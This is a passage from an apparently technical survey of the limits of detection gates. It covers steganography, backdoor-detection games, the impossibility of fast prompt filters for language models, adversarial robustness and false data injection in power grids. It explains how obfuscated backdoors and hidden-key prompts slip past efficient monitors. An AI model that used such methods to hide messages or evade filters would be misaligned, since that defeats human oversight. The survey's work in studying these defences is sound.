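The designer can know the generator's entire program and still have no usable gate, whereas knowing the frozen camera's pattern was enough to build a good one. Testing 100 strings together doesn't help if each has its own seed. Labelled examples don't help either, because if a working probe could be trained efficiently, training and running it would itself be an efficient test.

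Adding one bit to the input, as Bubeck and colleagues also do, makes the corruption harmful. Suppose a model has to report whether a string came from the generator or the noise source, and the added bit, placed at the front, gives the answer. A model that reads this bit is always right on clean inputs and always wrong when a corruption flips it. A gate with unlimited time could compare the first bit with the rest of the string and catch practically every flip, but to an efficient gate the input looks like 257 random bits both before and after the flip.

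### Perfect and computational secrecy

Steganography means hiding messages in innocent-looking communication, such as holiday photographs. An eavesdropper checking photographs for hidden messages has the same problem as a detection gate. Ordinary photographs are the clean inputs, and those with messages are the corrupted ones.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats this as a statistical test between the two distributions. He measures security by their relative entropy:

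$$D(P\,\Vert\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

A low relative entropy D limits every eavesdropper, however much computing power they have. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most √(D/2). A relative entropy of 0.02 therefore keeps the distance to 0.1 or less, and an eavesdropper with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 15% of the hidden messages. *Communications approach to image steganography* (2002) describes perfect security, in which photographs with and without messages have identical statistics. The eavesdropper then cannot tell them apart, just as a gate in the two-direction example cannot detect that a corruption has reversed the sign of u.

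In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn require only that the distributions of ordinary and message-carrying communication be computationally indistinguishable. They prove that steganography with this weaker secrecy is possible if one-way functions exist. A later paper with the same title, by Hopper, von Ahn and Langford, shows that one-way functions are also necessary, as is the ability to draw samples of ordinary communication. Their protocol chooses what to send from such samples, so every photograph that carries a message could be real and unaltered.

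Computational secrecy also allows communication that perfect secrecy rules out. *Public-Key Steganography* points out that, in models like Cachin's, two people who share no secret can't hide messages securely. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could try every private key the recipient might hold.

### A game about backdoors

In the examples so far, clean and corrupted inputs have different distributions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which the inputs have the same distribution and the attacker alters the model instead. The alteration, called a backdoor, makes the model give a different answer on one particular input, the trigger. Because the trigger comes from the ordinary data distribution, a gate must examine the model as well as the input to do better than chance.

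The model is a function that labels each string of n bits 0 or 1. It must belong to a known class of functions F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The attacker and the defender then play a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A random draw from that distribution determines the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
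4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input or f* with the trigger. The defender gets a full description of the function and can draw more random inputs with that function's labels. It then accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts the original function or rejects the backdoored one. Its confidence is its probability of winning against the best attacker. This equals ½ plus half the difference between its catch rate and its false alarm rate, so guessing gives ½.

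The defender's chances depend on the order of these steps. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 on exactly one input, and the attacker could see the trigger before choosing f. The attacker could pick an f that outputs 1 on the trigger and an f* that outputs 1 on another random input. Whether the defender received f or f*, the function would output 1 at a random input unrelated to the one the defender was given, so the defender could only guess.

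Christiano and his co-authors also don't let the attacker choose the trigger, because undetectable backdoors would then be too easy to insert. This limits what the results imply about real attackers, who may be able to choose the trigger.

### Defence by majority vote

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the highest confidence it can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

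Here d is the VC dimension of F, the measure of flexibility used in the learnability theorems, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof bounds the confidence between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these are above ½. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If it affects one in 1,000, the attacker can keep the defender's win rate barely above 50%.

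Rarer backdoors are easier to catch, even though they are harder to find by testing the model on random inputs. The defender already has the suspicious input and only needs to decide whether the model's behavior on it is an exception. The rarer the exception, the better the model's other answers show how the original model would have answered that input.

To relearn the function, the defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs (200,000 in the example) and labels them with the function it received. A learning algorithm then uses only these examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's output.

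When the function has a backdoor, a prediction can fail because the sample includes an input on which f* differs from f, which has a probability of at most one in five. The prediction can also fail when every label in the sample is right, because the algorithm is imperfect. With m − 1 examples, an algorithm by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth keeps the probability of this second kind of failure, averaged over random inputs, to at most d/m, which is 0.5% here.

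If at least half the votes are wrong, then at least a quarter of all votes must fail because of contaminated samples, or at least a quarter because of the algorithm's own mistakes. Voting almost eliminates the first kind of failure, because the samples are independent. With r votes, the probability that a quarter or more use contaminated samples is at most e^(−r/200), or about 0.005% for 2,000 votes. Voting helps less with the algorithm's own mistakes, because an input that is hard to predict from one sample may be hard to predict from all of them. The probability that a quarter or more of the votes fail for this reason is at most 4d/m, or 2%. With an original function, the defender raises a false alarm with probability at most 2d/m, or 1%. The average of the two error rates is at most about 1.5%, which gives the 98.5%.

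The procedure resembles an ensemble, but it compares each new model with the deployed model rather than with the other new models, so it can raise an alarm even when the new models all agree with one another.

The upper limit on confidence comes from an attacker who takes d inputs that F can label in every possible way. The attacker gives d − 1 of these inputs a probability of ε each and the last one the remaining probability. The attacker then labels the inputs at random and makes the backdoor flip the trigger's label. A random labelling with one label flipped is still random, so the defender has no evidence of the backdoor. The attacker can't insert a valid backdoor at the last input. The trigger is one of the other d − 1 inputs with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender loses half of those games.

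### Defenders with limited time

The Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth algorithm takes exponential time, so Christiano and his co-authors also ask what a polynomial-time defender can do. They call a class efficiently defendable if such a defender can reach any confidence below 1 against sufficiently rare backdoors. The required rarity can grow no faster than a polynomial in the input length and the inverse of the permitted error.

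Every class that an efficient algorithm can learn is efficiently defendable, because the defender can use that algorithm to make its predictions. The proof requires 922 votes for 99% confidence.

A defender can win even when no efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions, at least if the functions can consult a shared table of random answers. The proof uses a class of random functions, any two of which differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker therefore can't find a second function close enough to the original, and a defender that always accepts wins. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived.

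If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no polynomial-time defender can do noticeably better than a coin toss for the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation means that an efficient program can rewrite circuits so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent circuits it started from. The backdoor in the proof changes the answer on a single input out of 2ⁿ. The original function's answers look random, so the changed answer looks as plausible as the right one, and the obfuscation hides that the circuit treats one input specially.

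A defender with unlimited time would almost never lose this game. If a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class, the class's VC dimension is at most a million. With 256-bit inputs, ε is 2⁻²⁵⁶, so the voting defender would lose with probability less than 10⁻⁶⁹. A defender with limited time has all the evidence it needs but can't process it in time, as with the pseudorandom strings. If it also had the secret key that the attacker used to build the circuit, it could detect the trigger easily, even with limited time.

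Decision trees show that defence can also be much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time and branches left or right until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf that takes k checks to reach receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of them. The defender counts the checks that led to the answer and rejects if there were too many. For trees with at most s leaves and a permitted error of δ, it rejects when

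$$2^{-k} \le \frac{\delta}{s}$$

With s = 1,000 leaves and an error of δ = 1%, this means rejecting any input that takes 17 or more checks. False alarms are rare because the original tree has at most s leaves this deep, and each receives at most δ/s of the inputs, so together they receive at most δ.

The method catches backdoors because the two trees disagree on every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both. If reaching those leaves takes k and k* checks, such inputs make up at least 2^(−k−k*) of all inputs, and this fraction can't exceed ε. When ε is below δ²/s², or one in ten billion here, at least one of the two leaves must be deep enough to cause a rejection. The original tree rarely sends a random input to such a leaf, so the deep leaf is usually in the backdoored tree.

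This defence takes about as long as running the decision tree once and needs no examples. Algorithms that learn decision trees generally need a number of examples at least proportional to the input length, and Christiano and colleagues know of no proof that an efficient algorithm can learn such trees from random examples alone.

The paper calls the defence mechanistic because it uses the way the model reached its answer. Detectors that look for unusual activations, like EleutherAI's, have a similar aim, but the paper includes a cautionary example by Thomas Read. One formula outputs 1 when the last two of its 20 input bits are both 1. A backdoored version also outputs 1 when the first 19 bits are all 1. The two disagree on only one input, 19 ones followed by a zero. Read wrote the backdoored formula so that, on random inputs, every logic gate receives each combination of signals at least one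 time in eight, which means the trigger produces no rare combination at any gate. But if the defender first rewrites the formula in a simpler form, one part of it is active on only one random input in 524,288.

The paper leaves open whether shallow circuits, which lie between decision trees and general circuits, are efficiently defendable. Under a standard assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn them.

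### Filters weaker than the model they guard

The speed of a gate matters most when the model behind it is much more powerful. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study prompt filters, which are detection gates for large language models. A prompt filter reads a user's request and either passes it to the model or rejects it. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

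- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Its designers can train it on real data and by querying the model, but it has no full access to the model's internals.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors working in parallel.

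Under these assumptions, for any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a language model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful outputs. The second source generates prompts about as fast as the first, and the filter can't tell its prompts from the harmless ones. This is like steganography with the model as the recipient, because the model has enough computing time to find what the filter misses.

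Ball and colleagues also prove related results for stronger filters.

| What the filter checks | Setting | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The attacker has no secret arrangement with the model | Those significantly faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles |
| Prompts | The attacker and the model share a secret key | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions |
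| Prompts | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption |
| Outputs | Neither the filter nor the model can compute how harmful an output is | All polynomial-time filters, including ones slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles |

These theorems show only that some models defeat every filter of the stated kind. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum, a blockchain platform. That is a good reason not to claim that a prompt filter is secure against every attack, but it is weaker evidence that filters fail on the models companies train.

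One defense of the assumption that the filter runs faster than the model is that a filter as powerful as the model would raise the question of how to make the filter safe, and the operator could use it in place of the model. This is plausible for a filter that checks every request to a commercial chatbot. But an operator who guards a few high-stakes decisions might reasonably use more computation to check an input than to answer it.

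The paper concludes that filters outside the model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. The theorem supports a narrower claim, that a probe on a network's activations might detect something that a fast filter on the raw prompt can't. The activations contain no more information than the input, but they do contain the results of computation that a small filter couldn't perform. Detection isn't guaranteed, because the obfuscated circuits defeat efficient defenders who can read every part of the model.

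### Robust classifiers out of reach

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) ask whether limited computation explains why classifiers are vulnerable to small changes in their inputs. They list four possible explanations for this vulnerability. A robust classifier may not exist, finding one may take too much data, finding one may take too much computation, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

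To show that computation can be the obstacle, Bubeck and his two co-authors construct a task that a simple linear classifier can learn. A classifier that withstands large changes to the input also exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify it if computing time is unlimited. But statistical query algorithms, which learn from averages over the data rather than from individual examples, need an exponential number of steps to learn a classifier that withstands even tiny changes. Most known learning algorithms fit this description, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, but nearest-neighbour methods don't. Bubeck and his co-authors believe, but can't prove, that learning such a classifier is hard for all algorithms.

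The pseudorandom task later led to a fifth explanation, that a robust classifier may exist but take too long to run. Bubeck and colleagues also describe a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that makes its output easy to recognize. Here the secret is the two prime factors of a large number. A fast and accurate classifier exists, because someone could build the factors into it, but no efficient training procedure can find it from examples.

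Degwekar and colleagues point out that this classifier runs efficiently only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits. They fix this with error-correcting codes, which let the fast classifier tolerate changes to one-eighth of the bits. Their version also relies on a weaker assumption, that one-way functions exist.

The same distinction applies to gates. If the best gate is too slow to run, an operator could in principle wait longer for each decision. If a fast gate exists but training can't find it, waiting longer may not help, but learning a secret from whoever built the system might solve the problem immediately.

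Attackers also have limited computing budgets, and Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) use this to help the defender in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*. They take any task whose classifier is vulnerable to small changes and attach a short digital signature to each input. A gate rejects any input whose signature doesn't match. An attacker with unlimited computing power could forge a signature for an altered input, but an efficient attacker can't, so the error rate under attack stays as low as on clean inputs.

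They also construct a task in which the classifier must answer every input. Efficient attackers almost never fool it, but attackers with unlimited computation reduce it to guessing. They prove that any such gap requires problems that are hard to solve on average, so the approach has to assume that such problems exist. Whether it can help with practical tasks such as image classification remains open. It wouldn't detect the altered Kerikeri sign even if every car camera digitally signed its pictures, because someone changed the sign before any camera photographed it.

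### Whether natural corruptions hide this way

Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers doesn't account for running time, so we can't use it to derive limits on detectors from these hardness results. He also doubts that the results matter in practice, and calls their distributions "unnatural". He presumes that people can still recognize natural images after small changes, in which case some efficient process must be robust to them.

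Degwekar and colleagues give another reason for optimism. They prove that if a fast robust classifier exists for a task but no efficient algorithm can learn one, the task can be used to build one-way functions. If the task also has some further natural properties, it can be used to build a weak form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if classifying photographs could be used to build a cipher. They add that their definition of "hard to learn" is demanding, because a single efficient attack must defeat every efficient learner. A task that is hard in a milder sense might not yield any cryptography.

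Both arguments are persuasive for small changes that don't fool people, but less so for corruptions that people can't detect. People can't see that a photograph carries a well-hidden message, so human vision is no evidence that an efficient detector for such messages exists.

None of these papers identifies a natural corruption that a detector misses only because it lacks computing power. In each example, someone built the hard problem into the data or the model. The device with the faulty noise source comes closest to an accident, but its output is hard to recognize only because somebody designed the generator to imitate noise.

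A detector's failure doesn't by itself show that the computing budget is the limit, because overlapping distributions, too little training data or a poor algorithm could cause the same failure. A researcher would also need evidence that the clean and corrupted distributions differ, such as a slow detector that separates them, and a reason to think that no fast detector could. With current mathematics, ruling out every fast detector depends on unproven assumptions about what computers can't do efficiently.

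Smaller computing budgets can cause everyday problems too. Degwekar and colleagues note that one of their constructions works with a much smaller difference in speed than that between polynomial and exponential time. It requires only a problem that a slower class of programs can solve and a faster class can't. A car's gate could miss a corruption that a program with a few more seconds would catch. Kalita and Singh's consistency score, for example, may be too slow for such a gate. An operator can overcome this limit with faster hardware or a longer wait.

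## When the amount of training data sets the limit

Nobody knows the true data manifold of photographs, so a detector that measures distance from it must first estimate it from clean examples. Errors in that estimate can hide corruptions of about the same size, and waiting longer doesn't help if the detector's designer has too little data.

### How quickly an estimated manifold improves

Statisticians often measure the error of an estimated manifold by its Hausdorff distance from the true one, which is the largest distance from a point on either manifold to the nearest point on the other. Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues (2012), in *Manifold estimation and singular deconvolution under Hausdorff loss*, asked how small the best possible method can make the expected error on whichever manifold is hardest for it. If n clean points lie exactly on a smooth manifold of dimension d, the answer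 is

$$\text{error} \approx C\,n^{-2/d}$$

up to a logarithmic factor, where C doesn't depend on n. Halving the error therefore takes 2^(d/2) times as much data, or 32 times as much when d is 10. The number of pixels doesn't affect the exponent.

The proof compares a flat sheet with the same sheet plus a smooth bump of height γ. A limit on curvature forces the bump to be about √γ wide in each of the d directions, so it covers a share of about γ^(d/2) of the sheet. If that share is 1/n, the bump's height is about n^(−2/d), and all n points miss it about 37% of the time. When they all miss, no method can tell which sheet they came from. Many places on the sheet have the same problem, because if we divide it into n patches the size of the bump, about 37% of them contain no points.

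Other assumptions about the clean data give different rates.

| Assumption about the clean data | Best possible error, up to constants and logarithms | Data needed to halve it when d = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly on a manifold of limited curvature | n^(−2/d) | 32 times as much |
| Exactly on a smoother manifold, with k = 4 bounded derivatives | n^(−k/d) | 5.7 times as much |
| Limited noise at right angles to the manifold | n^(−2/(2+d)) | 64 times as much |
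| Gaussian noise in every direction | No better than 1/log n | At least the square of the original number |

*Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation* (Aamari and Levrard, 2017) gives the rate for smoother manifolds, and *Minimax Manifold Estimation* (Genovese, Perone-Pacifico and colleagues, 2010) gives the rate for noise at right angles to the manifold. These results have held up. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (2025) still cites the first three rates, and *Minimax Optimal Rates for Regression on Manifolds and Distributions* (2025) repeats the bound for Gaussian noise.

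Gaussian noise is so harmful because it blurs the manifold, and the designer has to undo the blur to recover fine detail. Increasing the sample from a million examples to a trillion would only halve the bound. Stray points do much less damage. If they make up half the sample and are scattered evenly through the space, the designer needs only about twice as many examples.

A gate may also need the manifold's direction at a point, to distinguish small changes along the manifold from small changes across it. Direction is harder to estimate than position. For a manifold with three bounded derivatives and d = 10, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data for position and 32 times as much for direction. Aamari and Levrard also show that if two parts of the manifold can be arbitrarily close together, no method can reliably estimate its direction, however many examples are available.

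Practical methods may fall far short of these rates. Genovese and colleagues proved the 2010 rate with an estimator that can't be run in practice. Their simple alternative has a guaranteed error that shrinks only like n^(−1/D), where D is the number of pixels. For MNIST's 784 pixels, halving the guaranteed error would take 2^784 times as much data. *Minimax adaptive estimation in manifold inference* (Divol, 2020) narrows the gap with a method that reaches the best rate for manifolds of limited curvature without requiring details such as bounds on the data's density.

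### Corruptions smaller than the error

Suppose the estimated manifold is within a distance e of the true one everywhere. To be sure of accepting every clean input, the gate must accept any input within e of the estimated manifold. If a corruption moves an input to a distance s from the true manifold, the input is at least s − e from the estimated one, so the gate is certain to reject it only if s is greater than 2e. A stricter gate could catch smaller corruptions, but it might also reject clean inputs where the estimate is poor.

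These rates apply when the designer knows only that the manifold is smooth. In the two-direction example, a designer who knows that the manifold is a straight line can fit its slope by least squares, with a typical error of 0.1/√n. With 10,000 points the error is 0.001, and quadrupling the data halves it. The clean data's spread of 0.1 along v then limits the gate far more than the error in the slope does. Neural networks may benefit from similar built-in assumptions about images.

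More data doesn't help this kind of gate with corruptions that stay on the manifold.

The measured dimensions of image datasets suggest that precision requires a lot of training data. This table applies the rate for noiseless data to the estimates by Pope and colleagues.

| Dataset | Estimated dimension | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 to 13 | 11 to 91 times as much |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 to 26 | 91 to 8,192 times as much |
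| ImageNet | 26 to 43 | 8,192 to 3 million times as much |

By this calculation, collecting enough images to halve the error might be practical for digits but not for ImageNet. The number of images needed could be even higher. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out that their nearest-neighbour method underestimates the dimension unless the sample is exponentially large in that dimension. Photographs also contain noise and may lie on several manifolds with edges, and the simple rate accounts for neither.

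However, nobody knows the constant C for photographs, so we can't calculate the current error from the rate. It might already be small enough for the corruptions an operator cares about.

Pope and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension affects how much data a classifier needs. They generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. With more free inputs, networks needed more pictures to reach a given test error, whereas enlarging the pictures made little difference. Real datasets mostly followed the same order, with some exceptions. But a classifier needs to learn only the boundary between classes, not the exact position of the manifold, so the experiments support the general trend but not the multipliers in the table.

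### Accuracy from one example, robustness from many

Robust decisions can require more data than accurate ones even when there is no curved manifold to estimate. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple task with two equally likely classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each input has D coordinates:

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma z$$

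Here z is standard normal noise and θ is an unknown vector of length √D, so its coordinates are typically of size 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times D^(1/4).

One labelled example is enough to train an accurate classifier. The designer multiplies the example by its label to get w = yx, and classifies a new input by the sign of w · x. Each coordinate of w is a very noisy estimate of the matching coordinate of θ, but the classifier is accurate because it combines the weak evidence from all the coordinates.

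For instance, let D be 10,000 and σ be 5, with every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1. The margin in favor of the correct class then averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier gets fewer than one in 1,000 examples wrong.

If an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25, a twentieth of the noise level, pushing every coordinate against w lowers the score by about 10,170 (0.25 times the sum of the absolute values of w's coordinates). This eliminates the average lead and raises the error rate to about 53%. If the designer knew θ exactly, the same attack would remove only a quarter of the lead and would almost never succeed.

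Averaging several examples reduces the noise in w. Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√D is enough for 99% accuracy under attack, where ε, the permitted change per coordinate, is at most 0.25. With fewer than a constant times ε²√D/log D examples, no learning algorithm does noticeably better than guessing.

After seeing the examples, anyone's best estimate of θ is some vector m, and the remaining uncertainty is normal. Given the examples, new inputs from the positive class are normally distributed around m, and those from the negative class are normally distributed around −m with the same covariance. The attacker subtracts m from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both distributions are then centred on zero, so the total variation distance between them is zero and any classifier is wrong half the time.

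This works as long as no coordinate of m is larger than ε. With few examples, m is small because the data contain little information about θ. The attacker can calculate m from the training data without knowing which classifier the designer chose. Unlimited computing power can't help the designer, because the missing information isn't in the examples.

The theorem describes how the required number of examples grows with D, but that number can be small. If σ stays at half of D^(1/4) and ε at 0.25, averaging needs three examples to reach 99% accuracy under attack at 10,000 coordinates, about seven at the 150,528 coordinates of an ImageNet photograph, and about 120 at 100 million.

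The result also applies to detectors, because Tramèr's reduction from detectors to classifiers needs no extra training data. A detector that is robust to changes of size ε in this task needs at least as many examples as a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. The bound is proportional to ε², so the minimum for the detector is a quarter of the minimum for a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε. Like the original theorem, this result covers small changes to each coordinate in one artificial task.

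Another task in the same paper shows that the amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the data's form. Each input coordinate in this task is +1 or −1, so rounding to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1. With rounding, one training example is enough for robust accuracy too, while linear classifiers without it still need many. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of training digits it needed for robustness. The step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

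### What larger models and synthetic data have achieved

In 2018, the amount of training data seemed to limit adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues used adversarial training, which alters the training images to fool the network as it learns and teaches it to label them correctly anyway. The network labeled almost all of the altered training images correctly, but only 47% of altered test images.

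Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues later reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 per pixel by training a large network on 500 million mostly synthetic images (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's 2026 audit of RobustBench reaches 75.28%, only about 1.6 percentage points more.

The tests in 2018 and 2024 weren't identical, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. Image generators for CIFAR-10 normally learn from its 50,000 training photographs, so synthetic images needn't contain any new observations. Much of the improvement probably came from using more computation to learn more from the same photographs. If so, the 47% reflected the training method as well as the amount of data. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which limits what any method can do in a particular task but doesn't determine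 how close a given network is to that limit.

To predict the benefits of further scaling, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the loss, a measure of error that includes performance under attack, with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{M^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of images. Enlarging the network shrinks only the first term, and adding images shrinks only the second. E remains however large both become, though more realistic synthetic images reduce it. The researchers estimate that accuracy under attack would level off near 90% even with unlimited, perfectly realistic data. Matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time.

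The 90% ceiling may reflect a fault in the test. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that the team's best network got wrong. On average, the three people got about 64% of them right. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the original object. Excluding these images raised the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The agreement with the predicted ceiling is suggestive at best, because only three people took part and all were from the research team.

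For about 39% of those 727 images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. A changed picture that clearly shows a different object may be close to an on-manifold corruption, even though the attack altered each pixel only slightly. A gate with more training data might detect faint traces of the attack, or it might detect nothing unusual.

Salvatore and colleagues give a geometric reason to doubt that current classifiers are close to human robustness. For each class, they studied the region of image space where a network is more than 90% confident. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network became confident, then measured how widely the results varied. Their measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ_j along the principal directions:

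$$\text{effective dimension} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

It gives about 1.02 for the clean points in the two-direction example, because nearly all their variance is along u. For real CIFAR-10 images of a single class it gives about 10. For images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class, it gives about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072.

These figures partly reflect the method, since images that start as random noise and change only slightly still vary in almost every direction. But because the changes are so small, nearly any noise image is close to one that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. An out-of-distribution detector that relies on the classifier's confidence would accept many such images.

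Training on far more images doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The researchers found similarly vast regions for CLIP, a model trained to match a massive collection of images with text, even when the text was gibberish. Across 18 networks, those with smaller effective dimensions tended to be more robust, but even the most robust had dimensions far from that of real images. This correlation doesn't show that reducing the dimension would make a network robust.

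### Comparisons at a fixed budget

Bartoldson and colleagues also compared different ways to use the same amount of computation. The previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under attack, about one percentage point higher. According to their fitted formula, the best way to use more computation is to increase the number of parameters and the number of images at roughly the same rate.

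The formula also predicts that a larger network can't reduce the loss below B/M^β + E if the set of images is fixed, and that more images can't reduce it below A/N^α + E if the network is fixed. But these predictions are for classifiers of one general design on one dataset, and M counts synthetic images, which more computation can produce.

For detectors, comparable evidence is hard to find. Labelled probes do better than unsupervised scores, which shows that labelled data helps, but not how much a gate would gain from more clean examples. To separate the limits set by data and computation, researchers could train the same type of gate on samples of increasing size and vary the computation it uses at each size. They would then compare catch rates at one false alarm rate, for corruptions of several sizes along and across the manifold. If extra computation stopped helping while extra clean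 examples still did, a shortage of data would be the more likely cause of the misses.

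## Checks that use more than a single input

More data and computation can bring a gate closer to the best possible one, but they don't change the total variation distance between clean and corrupted inputs, which limits how well any gate can separate them. To raise that limit, the gate needs information besides the input.

Photographs alone can't reveal that someone has swapped all the 80 and 100 signs in a district where the two are equally common and stand on similar roads. But suppose the gate also has a digital map that lists the correct limit for 98% of the signs. If it rejects every sign that disagrees with the map, its false alarm rate is 2% and its catch rate is 98%. This works because the combination of an 80 sign and a map entry of 100 is normally rare, even though each is common on its own.

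Write w for the extra observation. Any gate on x is also a gate on the pair (x, w), because it can ignore w, so

$$\mathrm{TV}(P_{xw}, Q_{xw}) \ge \mathrm{TV}(P_x, Q_x)$$

In the two-direction example, no gate that uses only the point can detect that a corruption has reversed the sign of u. If a second instrument also measures u, with an independent error whose standard deviation is 0.1, the two readings have opposite signs for 3.2% of clean points and 96.8% of corrupted ones. The total variation distance between the clean and corrupted distributions therefore rises from zero to 0.94.

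A second observation can raise the distance, which further processing of x can't do, but only if it carries information about the true signal and the corruption leaves that information intact. If the corruption also reverses the second instrument, or if someone edits the map as well as the sign, the gate does no better than chance. The joint test on 100 inputs and the defences that inspect the model also have an advantage because they observe more than one input.

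### A correct image with a wrong label

The simplest case is a clear photograph of a dog labeled "cat". The photograph and the word are each normal on their own, so a check has to examine them together.

Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, tested an existing method called SimiFeat, which finds wrong labels in training data. It converts each image into features with a pretrained network, finds the ten most similar images, and compares their labels with the image's own. If p_j is the share of neighbours with label j, an image labelled y scores

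$$s = \frac{p_y}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}}$$

A label with a low score is suspicious. If nine of an example's neighbours are labelled "dog" and one is labelled "cat", the label "dog" would score 0.99 for that example and "cat" would score 0.11.

The researchers put wrong labels on CIFAR-10 images and scored SimiFeat by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of wrong labels it caught and the share of its alarms that were correct. With 40% of the labels changed at random, it reached an F1 score of 0.91. When few labels were wrong, it did poorly because it overestimated the number of errors and raised many false alarms, which is a serious weakness for an operator who expects corruptions to be rare.

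To defeat the check, an attacker has to control the neighbours' labels too. A version of this happened in an experiment that always replaced a label with the next class in the list. At high error rates, neighbouring images often had the same wrong label, and performance fell. In datasets that also mark where each object is, the method had trouble with badly placed boxes. It also can't find an object that nobody marked, because there is no label to compare with the image.

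### Sensor readings that agree with one another

Networks of sensors provide a more exact example. Operators of a power grid estimate its state from many meters, and check whether the readings are consistent. With m readings z and n unknown state variables x, a standard linear approximation is

$$z = Hx + e$$

where H is a known table of numbers that describes the network and e is measurement error. The operator finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best by least squares. The residual, z − Hx̂, is the part of the readings that the estimate can't explain, and the operator suspects a bad reading if its length exceeds a threshold.

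Suppose two lines carry 100 and 50 megawatts into a third, which carries 150. The two incoming flows are the state variables, and each of the three lines has a meter. If the first meter wrongly reads 130, the readings are 130, 50 and 150. The best fit for the incoming flows is 120 and 40, which predicts readings of 120, 40 and 160. Each reading differs from its predicted value by 10, so the residual has a length of about 17 and the check can raise an alarm.

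If the third meter is also wrong by 30, the readings are 130, 50 and 180. They fit perfectly, and the operator concludes that the first line carries 130 megawatts. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved the general result. If an attacker adds false data of the form Hc, the estimate changes from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

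$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The attack leaves every coordinate of the residual unchanged, so no computation on the residual can reveal it. This is a pure case of on-manifold corruption. The consistent readings form a flat n-dimensional surface in m-dimensional space. The residual measures displacement from that surface, and adding Hc moves the readings parallel to it.

The result applies only to the residual, and an operator may have other information to check against. A sudden jump of 30 megawatts could look suspicious next to the previous estimate or the weather forecast. An attacker could introduce the error gradually, but would then have to keep the false history plausible as well.

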